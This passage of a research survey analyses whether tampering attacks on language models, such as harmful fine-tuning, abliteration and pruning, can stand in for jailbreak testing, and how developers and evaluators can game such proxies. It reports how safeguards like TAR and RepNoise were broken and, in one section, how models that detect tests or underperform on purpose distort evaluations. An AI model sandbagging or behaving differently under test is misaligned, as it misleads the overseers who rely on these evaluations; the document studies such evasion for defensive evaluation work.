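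From each search, the researchers kept the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. This limit stops the search from choosing a version that complies with everything but has lost its abilities. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful after full fine-tuning got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

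The most effective attack within the limit scored above 0.74 out of 1 on each of the 21 models. On 14 of them, it was a form of jailbreak-tuning, the combination of fine-tuning and a jailbreak that Murphy and colleagues developed. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning.

This is saturation, meaning that the attack succeeds against nearly every model and so cannot be used to tell them apart. Before tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64. Afterwards, the worst-case scores of all the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without a defence and 0.87 with the CRL defence. An evaluator using these scores as ceilings would have almost the same ceiling for every model.

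Larger models don't seem more resistant to tampering. In smaller searches of 30 settings, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

Milder attacks leave more room for differences between models. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. This fits Che and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning was one of the better predictors of jailbreak success. But a milder attack is also less likely to outperform the best jailbreak, so making the test more sensitive can weaken it as an upper bound.

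The results also depend on the grader. *TamperBench* mainly uses a language model that scores answers against a rubric, but it also tests a smaller model trained for the task. With the smaller grader, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.76 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.70 for CRL and 0.41 for TAR. TAR's lower score may partly reflect the damage it does to the model's abilities. Still, if every model scores near the maximum, an evaluator should check whether a different grader shows differences between them.

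### What surviving an attack is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much an evaluator learns when an attack fails. Let q₁ be the attack's success rate on unsafe models and q₀ its success rate on acceptable ones. For a closed model, "unsafe" can mean that future jailbreaks will break it, and "acceptable" that they won't. A failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and Kaur measures its evidential worth in bits:

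κ = |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

One bit of evidence for safety halves the odds of danger, and two bits divide them by four.

Suppose a tampering attack succeeds on 99% of unsafe models and 95% of acceptable ones. Then

if the attack succeeds: odds of danger × 0.99/0.95 ≈ odds × 1.04
if the attack fails: odds of danger × 0.01/0.05 = odds ÷ 5

An evaluator who began with a 50% belief that the model was unsafe would move to 51% if the attack succeeded and to 17% if it failed. A successful attack would therefore be very weak evidence about a closed model, although for an open-weight model it is itself the harm in question. A failed attack would be strong evidence of safety, worth 2.3 bits, but if half of all models were unsafe, the attack would fail on only 3 in 100.

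Kaur compares several kinds of test with invented success rates. The last row adds the tampering attack.

| Test | q₁ | q₀ | Independent trials | Worth if every trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 bits |
| Expert attack that separates the two groups | 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits |
| Expert attack that works on nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits |
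| Tampering attack | 99% | 95% | 1 | 2.32 bits |

One trial of an attack that separates the two groups provides more evidence than five trials of an attack that works on nearly everything, so the attack with the highest success rate is not the most informative.

The odds of danger also depend on what counts as a trial. Kaur treats an expert's whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before. By the same reasoning, a search over 40 fine-tuning settings is one trial. An evaluator who counted 40 independent failures at the rates above would divide the odds of danger by 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸, even though a single quirk of the safeguard might have caused all 40.

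The figure of 5 is the ratio of two small failure rates, 5% and 1%, so a small error in either can remove the benefit. Surviving the attack multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8 if the attack succeeds on 96% of unsafe models, and by 1.2 if it succeeds on 94%, which would make survival a slight sign of danger. The lower success rate could occur if developers trained some models specifically against fine-tuning and neglected jailbreaks.

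Kaur recommends measuring q₁ with positive controls, which are models known to have the suppressed ability. To be 95% confident that q₁ is at least 99%, an evaluator would need 299 successes in a row on independent models. No published collection of safeguards is nearly that large.

The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because doing so requires models that jailbreaks will not break, and nobody can identify these in advance. When q₀ is unknown, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on it, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence the test provides. But for attacks on refusal training, the only upper limit an evaluator can defend may be close to 100%, in which case the test would provide almost no evidence.

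The prospects are better for safeguards that remove knowledge, which *TamperBench* did not test. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models along with versions trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models can serve as examples that lack the knowledge, and unfiltered models with unlearning added can serve as examples that may only hide it. If fine-tuning brings out the knowledge in 90% of models that hide it and 10% of those that lack it, a successful attack multiplies the odds of hidden knowledge by 9 and a failed attack divides them by 9. This test would not measure what an attacker could achieve by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt.

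### Reporting the effort a safeguard takes to break

When nearly every model can eventually be jailbroken, an evaluator can report how much effort the jailbreak took. Computer security has long measured the computing effort needed to break a system, called its work factor. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this measure to jailbreaks. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations in each attempt, at about 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) for a forward pass. They plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used so far, and note where the curve reaches 50%.

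Such a curve can separate models that get the same yes-or-no result. But a model's rank can depend on the attack. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that received extra safety training through reinforcement learning. The JailBroken attack inserts requests into ready-made templates.

| Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
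| With extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The training made the model harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but much easier with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because GCG's strings of tokens were unlike the natural-language attacks used in training. They found a similar mismatch across model sizes. With GCG, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took about 20 times as much effort to break as the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but with templates it took only 2.8 times as much. If effort under one prompt attack can be a poor guide to effort under another, an evaluator has little reason to assume that effort under fine-tuning will be a good guide to either.

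Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, measured how much effort fine-tuning itself takes. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. They tested harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training.

All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose within the first 1,125 steps, as it did in the undefended model, so these defences often did little even to increase the effort the attack required.

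The curves also show why resistance at one budget is weak evidence of resistance at a larger one. Zloczower and colleagues cite an observation from earlier work on image classifiers that most realistic attackers who can run 100 rounds of an attack can also run 1,000. But more training doesn't always help the attacker. With a defence called VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.24 as the model lost general ability. An evaluator should therefore report the whole curve, or at least its highest point within a limit on lost ability.

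For a closed model, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a safeguard doesn't measure the effort of writing a jailbreak, which involves no fine-tuning. The number is useful only if safeguards that take more steps to remove also resist jailbreaks better.

Showing this would require the same kind of test as for any other proxy, on about 20 to 30 varied safeguards, but using the number of steps needed to remove each safeguard instead of the proxy's success rate. Nobody has published such a study. The PATCHER paper comes closest with its five defences, but it compared success after a fixed number of steps.

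The effort figure would also have to be stable. A higher learning rate can remove a safeguard in fewer steps, so the number of steps should vary more between safeguards than between reasonable fine-tuning recipes. Zloczower and colleagues note that they took their early measurements while the learning rate was still rising towards its peak, so a shorter attack with its own schedule might need fewer steps than their curves suggest.

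If a safeguard survives the whole budget, an evaluator should record it as taking more than, say, 3,375 steps, as medical researchers do with patients still alive when a trial ends. Leaving out such safeguards would discard the strongest ones, and entering 3,375 as the exact figure would understate their strength. Another problem is that the fine-tuning in very long attacks may teach the model knowledge it never had. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same training to a model known to lack the knowledge, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

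### The best tamper resistance reported in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 review that *TamperBench* cites, Casper and colleagues noted that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

The strongest result of 2025 came from O'Brien and colleagues, who used a list of keywords to screen the training text for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. In one version, a small classifier also checked some of the flagged documents before removal. The stricter version used keywords alone and removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. The screening took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten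 times as much as the post-training safeguards used for comparison.

PATCHER is one of the stronger recent defences for refusal. During safety training, its developers repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, record how the weights change, and train the model to stay safe when they add that change to its weights. They save compute by reusing each recorded change for many training steps. After 2,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, PATCHER was 38 percentage points ahead of ordinary safety training, but only 5 points ahead when the harmful examples came from Toxic-DPO. Much of its resistance therefore seems specific to harmful data like that used in training.

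The longest-lasting defence in Zloczower and colleagues' tests was VAA on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07 in 3,375 steps. But the defended model scored 0.43 for general ability at release, compared with 0.66 for the undefended version, and VAA did much worse on other models.

Step counts from these studies are not directly comparable because the amount of data per step differed. The PATCHER experiments used 4 examples per step and Zloczower and colleagues used 8, so the attacks processed 8,000 and 27,000 examples in total, counting repeats. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack processed about 30,000 tokens per step, if its 300 million tokens were spread over all 10,000 steps.

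By any of these counts, the filtered models are the best candidates for an argument from survival. To cover attackers who bring their own information, an evaluator would also have to fine-tune the models and then put relevant documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried this combination, and it defeated every defence they tested, including filtering combined with safeguards added after training.

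## How a proxy attack can be gamed

If a company may release a model only when a proxy attack gives a good enough result, people have a reason to improve the result whether or not the model gets safer. A developer can train the safeguard to resist that attack. A developer or an evaluator can run the attack in several ways and report the most convenient result. The model may also behave differently during a test. None of this requires dishonesty. Tuning a safeguard until the usual test stops breaking it is ordinary engineering, but afterwards the test may no longer predict how well the safeguard resists unforeseen jailbreaks.

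### Training a safeguard against the proxy

An experiment in *TamperBench* shows how much such tuning can change a result. Some safeguards were designed for weaker attackers than the benchmark's, so the researchers also built a weakened fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. For each of three unprotected models, they tried 40 settings of this attack to find the most damaging one. They then tuned two safeguards, Booster and a variant of TAR, to minimize harmfulness after that attack. Against the tuned safeguards, they searched again for the best settings of both the weakened and the full-strength attack.

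Tuning lowered Booster's harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. It lowered the TAR variant's score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both safeguards, tuned or not, still scored at least 0.82.

The researchers searched the weakened attack's settings again after the tuning, so the 0.07 does not depend on one setting. Booster had become better at resisting short attacks with little harmful data, which a company that sells fine-tuning and screens its customers' data might want. But an evaluator who used the weakened attack as a proxy for stronger ones would have badly misjudged Booster's resistance to them. Checking the model's general abilities would not have raised suspicion either, because in five of six cases the safeguards harmed those abilities less after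 tuning. The experiment did not include jailbreaks, so it does not show whether the tuned Booster resisted them any better.

Defences against prompts have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, success rates rose above 90% for most of them. Circuit Breakers, one of the 12, had used examples of known attacks in training, and the adapted attack succeeded on every request. Work on image classifiers had already shown that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. Training that keeps searching for new attacks does better, but only against the kind of attack it searches for.

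Kuo and colleagues tested two safeguards built to resist fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. With SEAM, harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's other abilities. They attacked both safeguards with abliteration, which needs no fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. They then added abliteration to the safeguards' training, which cut its success by 10% to 20%. An evaluator could have used abliteration as an independent check on the original safeguards, but it is less independent for models trained against it.

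### Why optimisation breaks a valid correlation

An evaluator validates a proxy by measuring how its scores correlate with jailbreak success across past safeguards. The correlation describes those safeguards, most of which developers did not choose for their proxy scores. A safeguard can score high because it is strong or because the proxy overestimates its strength, and when a developer picks the safeguard with the highest score, both tend to contribute to that score.

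*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. If three options are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average.

Suppose a developer tries n versions of a safeguard. Across versions, the true fall in jailbreak success averages 30 points with a standard deviation of 10. The proxy reading is the true fall plus an error with a standard deviation of 7.5. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, and their correlation with the true fall is 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. Let eₙ be the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. If everything is normally distributed, the version with the highest reading has, on average,

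proxy reading = 30 + 12.5 × eₙ
true fall = 30 + 0.8 × 10 × eₙ

When the developer uses the proxy to choose among 100 versions, the proxy reading is 61 points and the true fall is 50. The reading is too high, but this choice still gains the developer 20 points. The evaluator can correct the reading with the line fitted to past safeguards, which here is 30 + 0.64 × (reading − 30) and gives 50. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind.

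Now suppose that one version in 50 defeats the proxy attack without resisting jailbreaks, perhaps because it makes fine-tuning unstable. The developer will choose this version whenever it turns up because its proxy reading is 80, even though its true fall is 0.

| Versions tried | True fall if no version defeats the proxy | Chance that at least one does | Average true fall overall |
|---|---|---|---|
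| 1 | 30 | 2% | 29 |
| 10 | 42 | 18% | 35 |
| 50 | 48 | 64% | 17 |
| 100 | 50 | 87% | 7 |

Trying 10 versions is better than trying one, but trying 100 is much worse. The validation data would probably have given no warning, because a set of 20 safeguards from the same population has a 67% chance of containing no such version (0.98²⁰), and the correlation in that set would be about 0.8. The fitted line does not help either, because it converts a reading of 80 into a predicted fall of 62 points. Training directly against the proxy is a more intensive search than trying 100 versions, since every training step adjusts the model's weights to improve the proxy result.

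Whether more selection helps or hurts depends on how common very large errors are. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it, and examines how well M and G correlate among only the options with the highest M. With normally distributed errors, this correlation shrinks slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. In the example where no version defeats the proxy, the correlation is 0.8 across all versions, 0.48 among the top tenth and 0.38 among the top hundredth.

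If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the top options, and stricter selection makes the true result worse. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such errors, an overall correlation of 0.9 justifies discarding only about half of the options, and keeping just the top 1% would require 0.99995. By contrast, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a "benign" regime in which large true gains are more common than large errors, so selection keeps helping.

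*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when neither the error nor the goal has a heavy tail. For a heavy-tailed error, it gives an example in which too much optimisation does harm.

An evaluator with 20 or 30 safeguards cannot measure how often extreme errors occur, but has reason to expect them. A safeguard can get an excellent proxy score by stopping the attack from working at all, without being any safer.

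### Safeguards that break the attack without removing the weakness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found seven such safeguards among nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference. An attack on a classifier usually follows the model's gradients to find a small change in the picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The seven defences left the attack without useful gradients, for example by adding randomness or steps that have no gradient. The classifiers still mislabelled slightly altered pictures, but the standard attacks could no longer find those pictures. Using attacks designed to work around this problem, the researchers broke six of the defences completely and the seventh partly.

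TAR seems to have worked partly in a similar way. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that some fine-tuning attacks on a TAR model produced very large gradients in their first few steps. They suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights wrecked the model before the attack could restore its knowledge of hazardous biology. When they started fine-tuning more gently, the attack consistently recovered most of that knowledge.

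Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned TAR and RepNoise models on data unrelated to the suppressed subject. This largely restored the suppressed knowledge, which should not have happened if the models had lost it. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. The safeguards were good at blocking the attacks their developers tested, but they left much of the harmful ability in place.

Training against tampering can also make a model easier to misuse in other ways. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 22% of the harmful requests in one general test and 4% in another. The latest version trained with TAR to remove hazardous biology knowledge complied with 32% and 19%, without any attack. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training partly erased the model's earlier refusal training. An evaluator who looked only at resistance to tampering would have missed this loss of safety. The requests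 covered many kinds of harm besides biology, so the result doesn't show that TAR failed at its own task.

### Choosing which result to report

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested its method, TAR, against 28 fine-tuning attacks and called it the first to withstand the testing the paper considered. The main table gave the average over all 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these used the same data with different settings, and that only two used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard. The 2024 paper had reported the LoRA result, but it had little effect on the average. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% on a multiple-choice test, the score from guessing, and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, although an attacker could reach 60% by using either of those two.

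Chance can affect the measured result as much as averaging can. In the original tests of TAR, two attacks failed completely and a third brought the biology score back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times with different random seeds, and each exceeded 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR. The original RepNoise tests used code that always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating a test would always give the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, at two of the learning rates the worst of five runs was about as harmful as a run on the unprotected model.

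The published figures for both safeguards fell within the range of these reruns, so the developers had reported real results, but from only one run each. If an attack breaks a safeguard in 40% of independent runs, a single run will miss the weakness 60% of the time, while five runs will all miss it only 8% of the time.

Even the format of the test can change the result. An early TAR model scored near 25% on the biology questions in their standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies.

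According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The attacks that broke it in the reruns took 1,000 steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" in its published abstract.

A similar gap between developers' claims and outside results exists across the field, but it may be smaller than *TamperBench* suggests when it contrasts thousands of steps with several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the source of that contrast, gives the developers' claims in examples and only the outside results in steps, and one step can process many examples. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps would process 19,200 examples, which is within the range that developers claim. TAR is a clearer case because both the claim and the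 successful attacks are measured in steps.

An evaluator who wants a dramatic result can also choose which success rate to report. Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration on a SEAM model with 96 different settings. A setting picked at random succeeded on 4% of requests. The setting that did best on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58%. For 73% of requests, at least one of the 96 settings succeeded. All three figures are correct, but a reader needs to know how many tries each one is based on.

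Evaluators can make the same mistake when they validate a proxy. With 10 safeguards, a correlation above 0.63 is statistically significant at the usual level. An evaluator who tries 20 unrelated and useless proxies has a 40% chance of finding at least one with a correlation that high. Proxy attacks often resemble one another, which lowers the chance, but trying different graders and sets of requests gives the evaluator more results to pick from. The evaluator should therefore fix the attack, its settings, the grader and the requests before looking at any jailbreak results.

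### Models that behave differently under test

A model may perform below its real ability during a test, or detect the test and behave more safely than it would with ordinary users. Developers have reported signs that some models can detect when they are being tested.

Underperformance mainly lowers q₁, the proxy's success rate on unsafe models. It has less effect on q₀, the success rate on acceptable models, because those models have less harmful ability to withhold. Suppose an attack normally succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by 9. If underperformance hides a fifth of the successes on unsafe models, q₁ falls to 72%, and a failed attack divides the odds by only 3.2. An evaluator who started with even odds and did not know about the underperformance would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%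 when it was really 24%.

The jailbreak results used for validation can have the same fault. If a model recognises test prompts and refuses them more often than it would refuse real users, jailbreaks will look less successful than they are. The proxy may then wrongly appear to be a safe upper bound on jailbreak success.

### Counter-measures and their limits

An evaluator can make it harder to train against the proxy by sealing the attack, which means keeping its data and settings secret until the developer has frozen the safeguard. This works only if the developer gets few attempts. A developer who submits 100 versions and learns each score can select for resistance to a sealed attack almost as well as to a public one. Developers also know that evaluators use fine-tuning, so sealing its settings hides less than sealing a different kind of attack would. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues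 that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, since users of open-weight models can alter prompts or internal representations much more easily.

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to favour a good result, and they try things the developer did not think of. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they were given. In a subset of cases that allowed a comparison, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. But most tampering attacks require access to the weights, and the developer decides who gets it. Researchers who publish broken defences may also stop at the first success, so their results show that a safeguard can fail but not how often.

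Searching over attack settings, as *TamperBench* does, and repeating the search with several random seeds prevents a developer from relying on one weak version of an attack. Casper and colleagues warn that testing every possibility would take too much computing, so some weaknesses will remain undiscovered. The highest score from a search also tends to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If 40 settings were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.065 too high on average. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the winning setting again on new requests.

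Reporting results throughout fine-tuning makes it harder to pick a favourable stopping point. *TamperTest* monitors a model throughout an attack and summarises its resistance in a single figure, the tamper resistance integral. This figure could still hide a brief peak in harmfulness, so the evaluator should also publish the curve it summarises.

A utility requirement rules out safeguards that pass by ruining the model, but its result depends on which abilities the evaluator tests, so the developer should not choose the tests. Qi and colleagues found that the latest TAR model's score fell from 66% to 55% on a broad test of knowledge, which a lenient requirement might have accepted. On school maths problems, it fell from 74% to 5%.

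Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence has broken an attack without fixing the weakness, and several of them apply to tampering. An evaluator should be suspicious if a short attack does better than a long one, if a bigger budget doesn't help, or if an attacker with less access does better than one with more. PAIR's greater success than fine-tuning against PATCHER resembles the last sign, though it is weaker evidence because fine-tuning does not include prompting as a special case. The absence of these signs proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the list misses some defences that also break attacks without fixing the weakness, although researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test.

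Positive controls can reveal an attack that doesn't work, because it will fail on them too. They would probably not have revealed the problem with TAR, because the unstable gradients arose in the protected model. They also make q₁ too high if they perform at full ability and the model under test does not. Some controls should therefore be models known to underperform on tests, but these may not underperform in the same way as the model under test.

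Once developers know about a proxy and have a reason to do well on it, the evaluator should validate it again on safeguards built after that point. The evaluator should start with the safeguard that has the best proxy score, because selection makes it the most likely to have a large error. In the earlier example, the true results of ordinary safeguards scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 6 points. A version that defeated only the proxy would fall 62 points below the line, so one test with held-out jailbreaks would expose it.

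Milder gaming is harder to detect. A single safeguard could easily fall 10 points below the line by chance, but an average shortfall of 10 points across four safeguards would be more than three standard errors from zero. The evaluator would therefore need several safeguards from developers who had worked with the same proxy, and new held-out jailbreaks each time, because developers will start training against the old ones too.

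## Deciding what the proxy may be used for, and reporting it

Drug regulators grade surrogate endpoints and allow different uses for each grade. Evaluators can do the same with proxy attacks, because evidence too weak to certify a safeguard may still help them choose which of two safeguards to develop further.

### A procedure in six steps

| Step | The proxy passes if |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The evaluator has recorded the outcome, attacker, period and class of safeguards before seeing any jailbreak results, and some possible result would refute the claim |
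| 2. Estimate the safeguard-level association | At least 10 independent safeguards, and preferably 20 to 30, give a slope whose 95% confidence interval lies above zero, and a line fitted to the others predicts each one |
| 3. Check for causes of divergence | Tests for side effects, damaged abilities, differences between requests and safeguards outside the model show no warning sign |
| 4. Test the bound | No private jailbreak, and none invented after the developer froze the model, does better than the proxy |
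| 5. Rule out saturation | The proxy's results for weak and strong safeguards differ by more than its results in repeated runs on one safeguard |
| 6. Control gaming | The developer did not know the attack's settings, or the proxy has passed again on safeguards built since developers learned of it |

An evaluator can skip step 4 when ranking safeguards or predicting jailbreak success, and step 2 when establishing an upper bound. Both uses require the other four steps. For an open-weight model, where tampering is itself the threat, the evaluator needs only a clear claim and the strongest attack available.

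The numbers in the table are judgements. Even a perfect record can be weak evidence if it covers only a small number of safeguards. If a bound holds for 12 out of 12 independent safeguards, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% (a one-sided 95% limit). It takes 29 safeguards without a failure to bring that limit below 10%.

A proxy can pass step 4 and fail step 5, since a saturated attack may still be an upper bound on jailbreaks. Kaur points out that if the proxy succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models, even its failure is no evidence of safety. Saturation usually shows up in the data for step 2, because the evaluator cannot estimate a slope if the proxy gives every safeguard the same result.

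Failing step 3 may mean only that the claim is too broad. For example, if the deployed system has filters that the proxy cannot test, the evaluator can limit the claim to the model's answers before filtering and test the filters separately.

### Grades of evidence

Fleming and Powers sort trial endpoints into four levels. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* (Schuster Bruce, Brhlikova and colleagues, 2019) compares these with three levels proposed by Ciani and colleagues, which cover only surrogates. The last column adds a counterpart for proxy attacks.

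| Fleming and Powers | Ciani and colleagues | Medical example | Proxy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: true measure of clinical efficacy | None | Death | No proxy: the evaluator runs the attack that the claim is about |
| Level 2: validated surrogate | Level 1: randomised trials link effects on the surrogate to effects on the outcome | Blood pressure, for several classes of drug | Validated for a stated class of safeguards |
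| Level 3: reasonably likely to predict benefit | Level 2: observational studies find a consistent association | Large, lasting falls in the amount of HIV in the blood | Reasonably likely to predict |
| Level 4: correlate | Level 3: the link is biologically plausible | Hematocrit in kidney failure | Mere correlate |

A proxy attack would count as validated if it had passed every step its use requires on at least 20 independent safeguards of the stated class. An evaluator could then use it in place of some jailbreak tests on another safeguard of that class. A proxy is reasonably likely to predict if its results agree across several independent safeguards and at least one private or later jailbreak, and there is a credible explanation for the agreement. It can support a provisional decision while the evaluator collects more evidence. A proxy is a mere correlate if it is supported only by an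 association across requests or checkpoints, or by a plausible argument. Developers can still use it to look for weaknesses.

The two medical scales treat correlation differently. A consistent association in observational studies is enough for Ciani's middle level, but Fleming and Powers warn that a Level 4 measure can also be strongly correlated with patients' outcomes. HDL cholesterol had that kind of association before torcetrapib failed. The closest counterpart for a proxy attack is a request-level association, so Fleming and Powers's stricter reading is safer.

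Fleming and Powers assign Levels 2 and 3 only for a particular disease and class of treatment, and sometimes only for a large enough effect. In pulmonary arterial hypertension, they accept the distance a patient can walk in six minutes as a validated surrogate if it increases by more than 40 metres. A grade for a proxy attack could be limited in the same way, for example "validated for refusal training when the proxy's success rate falls by at least 20 points".

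Regulators often accept surrogates well below the top grade. Schuster Bruce and colleagues examined 51 medicines that the European Medicines Agency authorised through two fast routes between 2011 and 2018. The main trials for 46 of them relied on surrogates. The researchers found no studies validating any of those surrogates, though they may have missed relevant studies.

### Grading the tampering attacks

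No tampering attack has yet earned the top grade as a proxy for jailbreaks. The published experiments support roughly these grades:

| Attack and use | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning as an upper bound, for unlearning | Reasonably likely | It did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models, but those came from only eight methods |
| Harmful fine-tuning as an upper bound, for refusal training | Mere correlate | It beat five prompt attacks on eight models, but PAIR beat it against five other defences |
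| Harmful fine-tuning as a predictor | Mere correlate | It returned most unlearned models to nearly the same score |
| Pruning as a predictor | Mere correlate | Its association with prompt attacks held for a private attack, but mostly rests on checkpoints |
| Latent and embedding attacks, for either use | Mere correlate | Their associations weakened for the private attack, and limited searches can miss what a prompt would find |

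Pruning is the most borderline case. Its record is better than that of latent attacks and about equal to that of harmless fine-tuning. If a reanalysis with one checkpoint per unlearning method found the same association, there would be a good case for giving pruning the middle grade for unlearning. That grade would not apply to refusal training, where the association was unclear.

The grade for fine-tuning as a bound on unlearning applies only if the fine-tuning attack is strong. A recipe that dilutes harmful examples with harmless ones, or stops after an arbitrary number of steps, would need its own evidence. The middle grade also seems high, because a single private attack beat fine-tuning on 5 of the 65 models. That grade is defensible for a provisional decision with follow-up tests, but not for a guarantee.

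### A prediction from twelve safeguards

Here is an invented case. An evaluator has run a proxy attack and a set of held-out jailbreaks on 12 safeguards, all of them forms of refusal training. The safeguards lowered the proxy's success by 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and the fitted line is

fall in jailbreak success = 2 + 0.6 × fall in proxy success

The results scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 6 points. A new refusal-training safeguard lowers the proxy's success by 30 points, so the line predicts that jailbreak success will fall by 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 20 points. The 95% prediction interval is

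20 ± 2.23 × 6 × √(1 + 1/12) ≈ 20 ± 14

or about 6 to 34 points. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new safeguard's own scatter around the line, and the 1/12 for uncertainty about the line's height at the average. The multiplier is 2.23 instead of the usual 1.96 because 12 safeguards give only a rough estimate of the scatter. If jailbreaks succeed on 60% of requests without the safeguard, the evaluator should expect them to succeed on somewhere between 26% and 54% with it.

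The uncertainty grows as a safeguard's proxy result moves away from the average of 30. Allowing for this, the surrogate threshold effect is about 20 points. The new safeguard exceeds it, so the evaluator can claim some benefit against jailbreaks. To claim that jailbreak success falls by at least 10 points, the evaluator would need proxy success to fall by about 37 points, which is more than this safeguard achieves.

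R² in this example is 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.88. Many statisticians would call that mediocre, and 12 safeguards are too few for the top grade, but the proxy is still good enough to show whether the new safeguard helps at all.

Now suppose that the new safeguard uses unlearning instead. The formula still gives 6 to 34 points, but it assumes that the new safeguard will stray from the line only about as far as the old ones did. A whole class of safeguards could lie above or below the line, and 12 safeguards from one class cannot show how far. If the heights of the lines for different classes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two classes would have a variance of 2 × 10² = 200. The interval would then be roughly

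20 ± 1.96 × √(6² × (1 + 1/12) + 200) ≈ 20 ± 30

which runs from −10 to 50 and includes safeguards that make jailbreaks easier.

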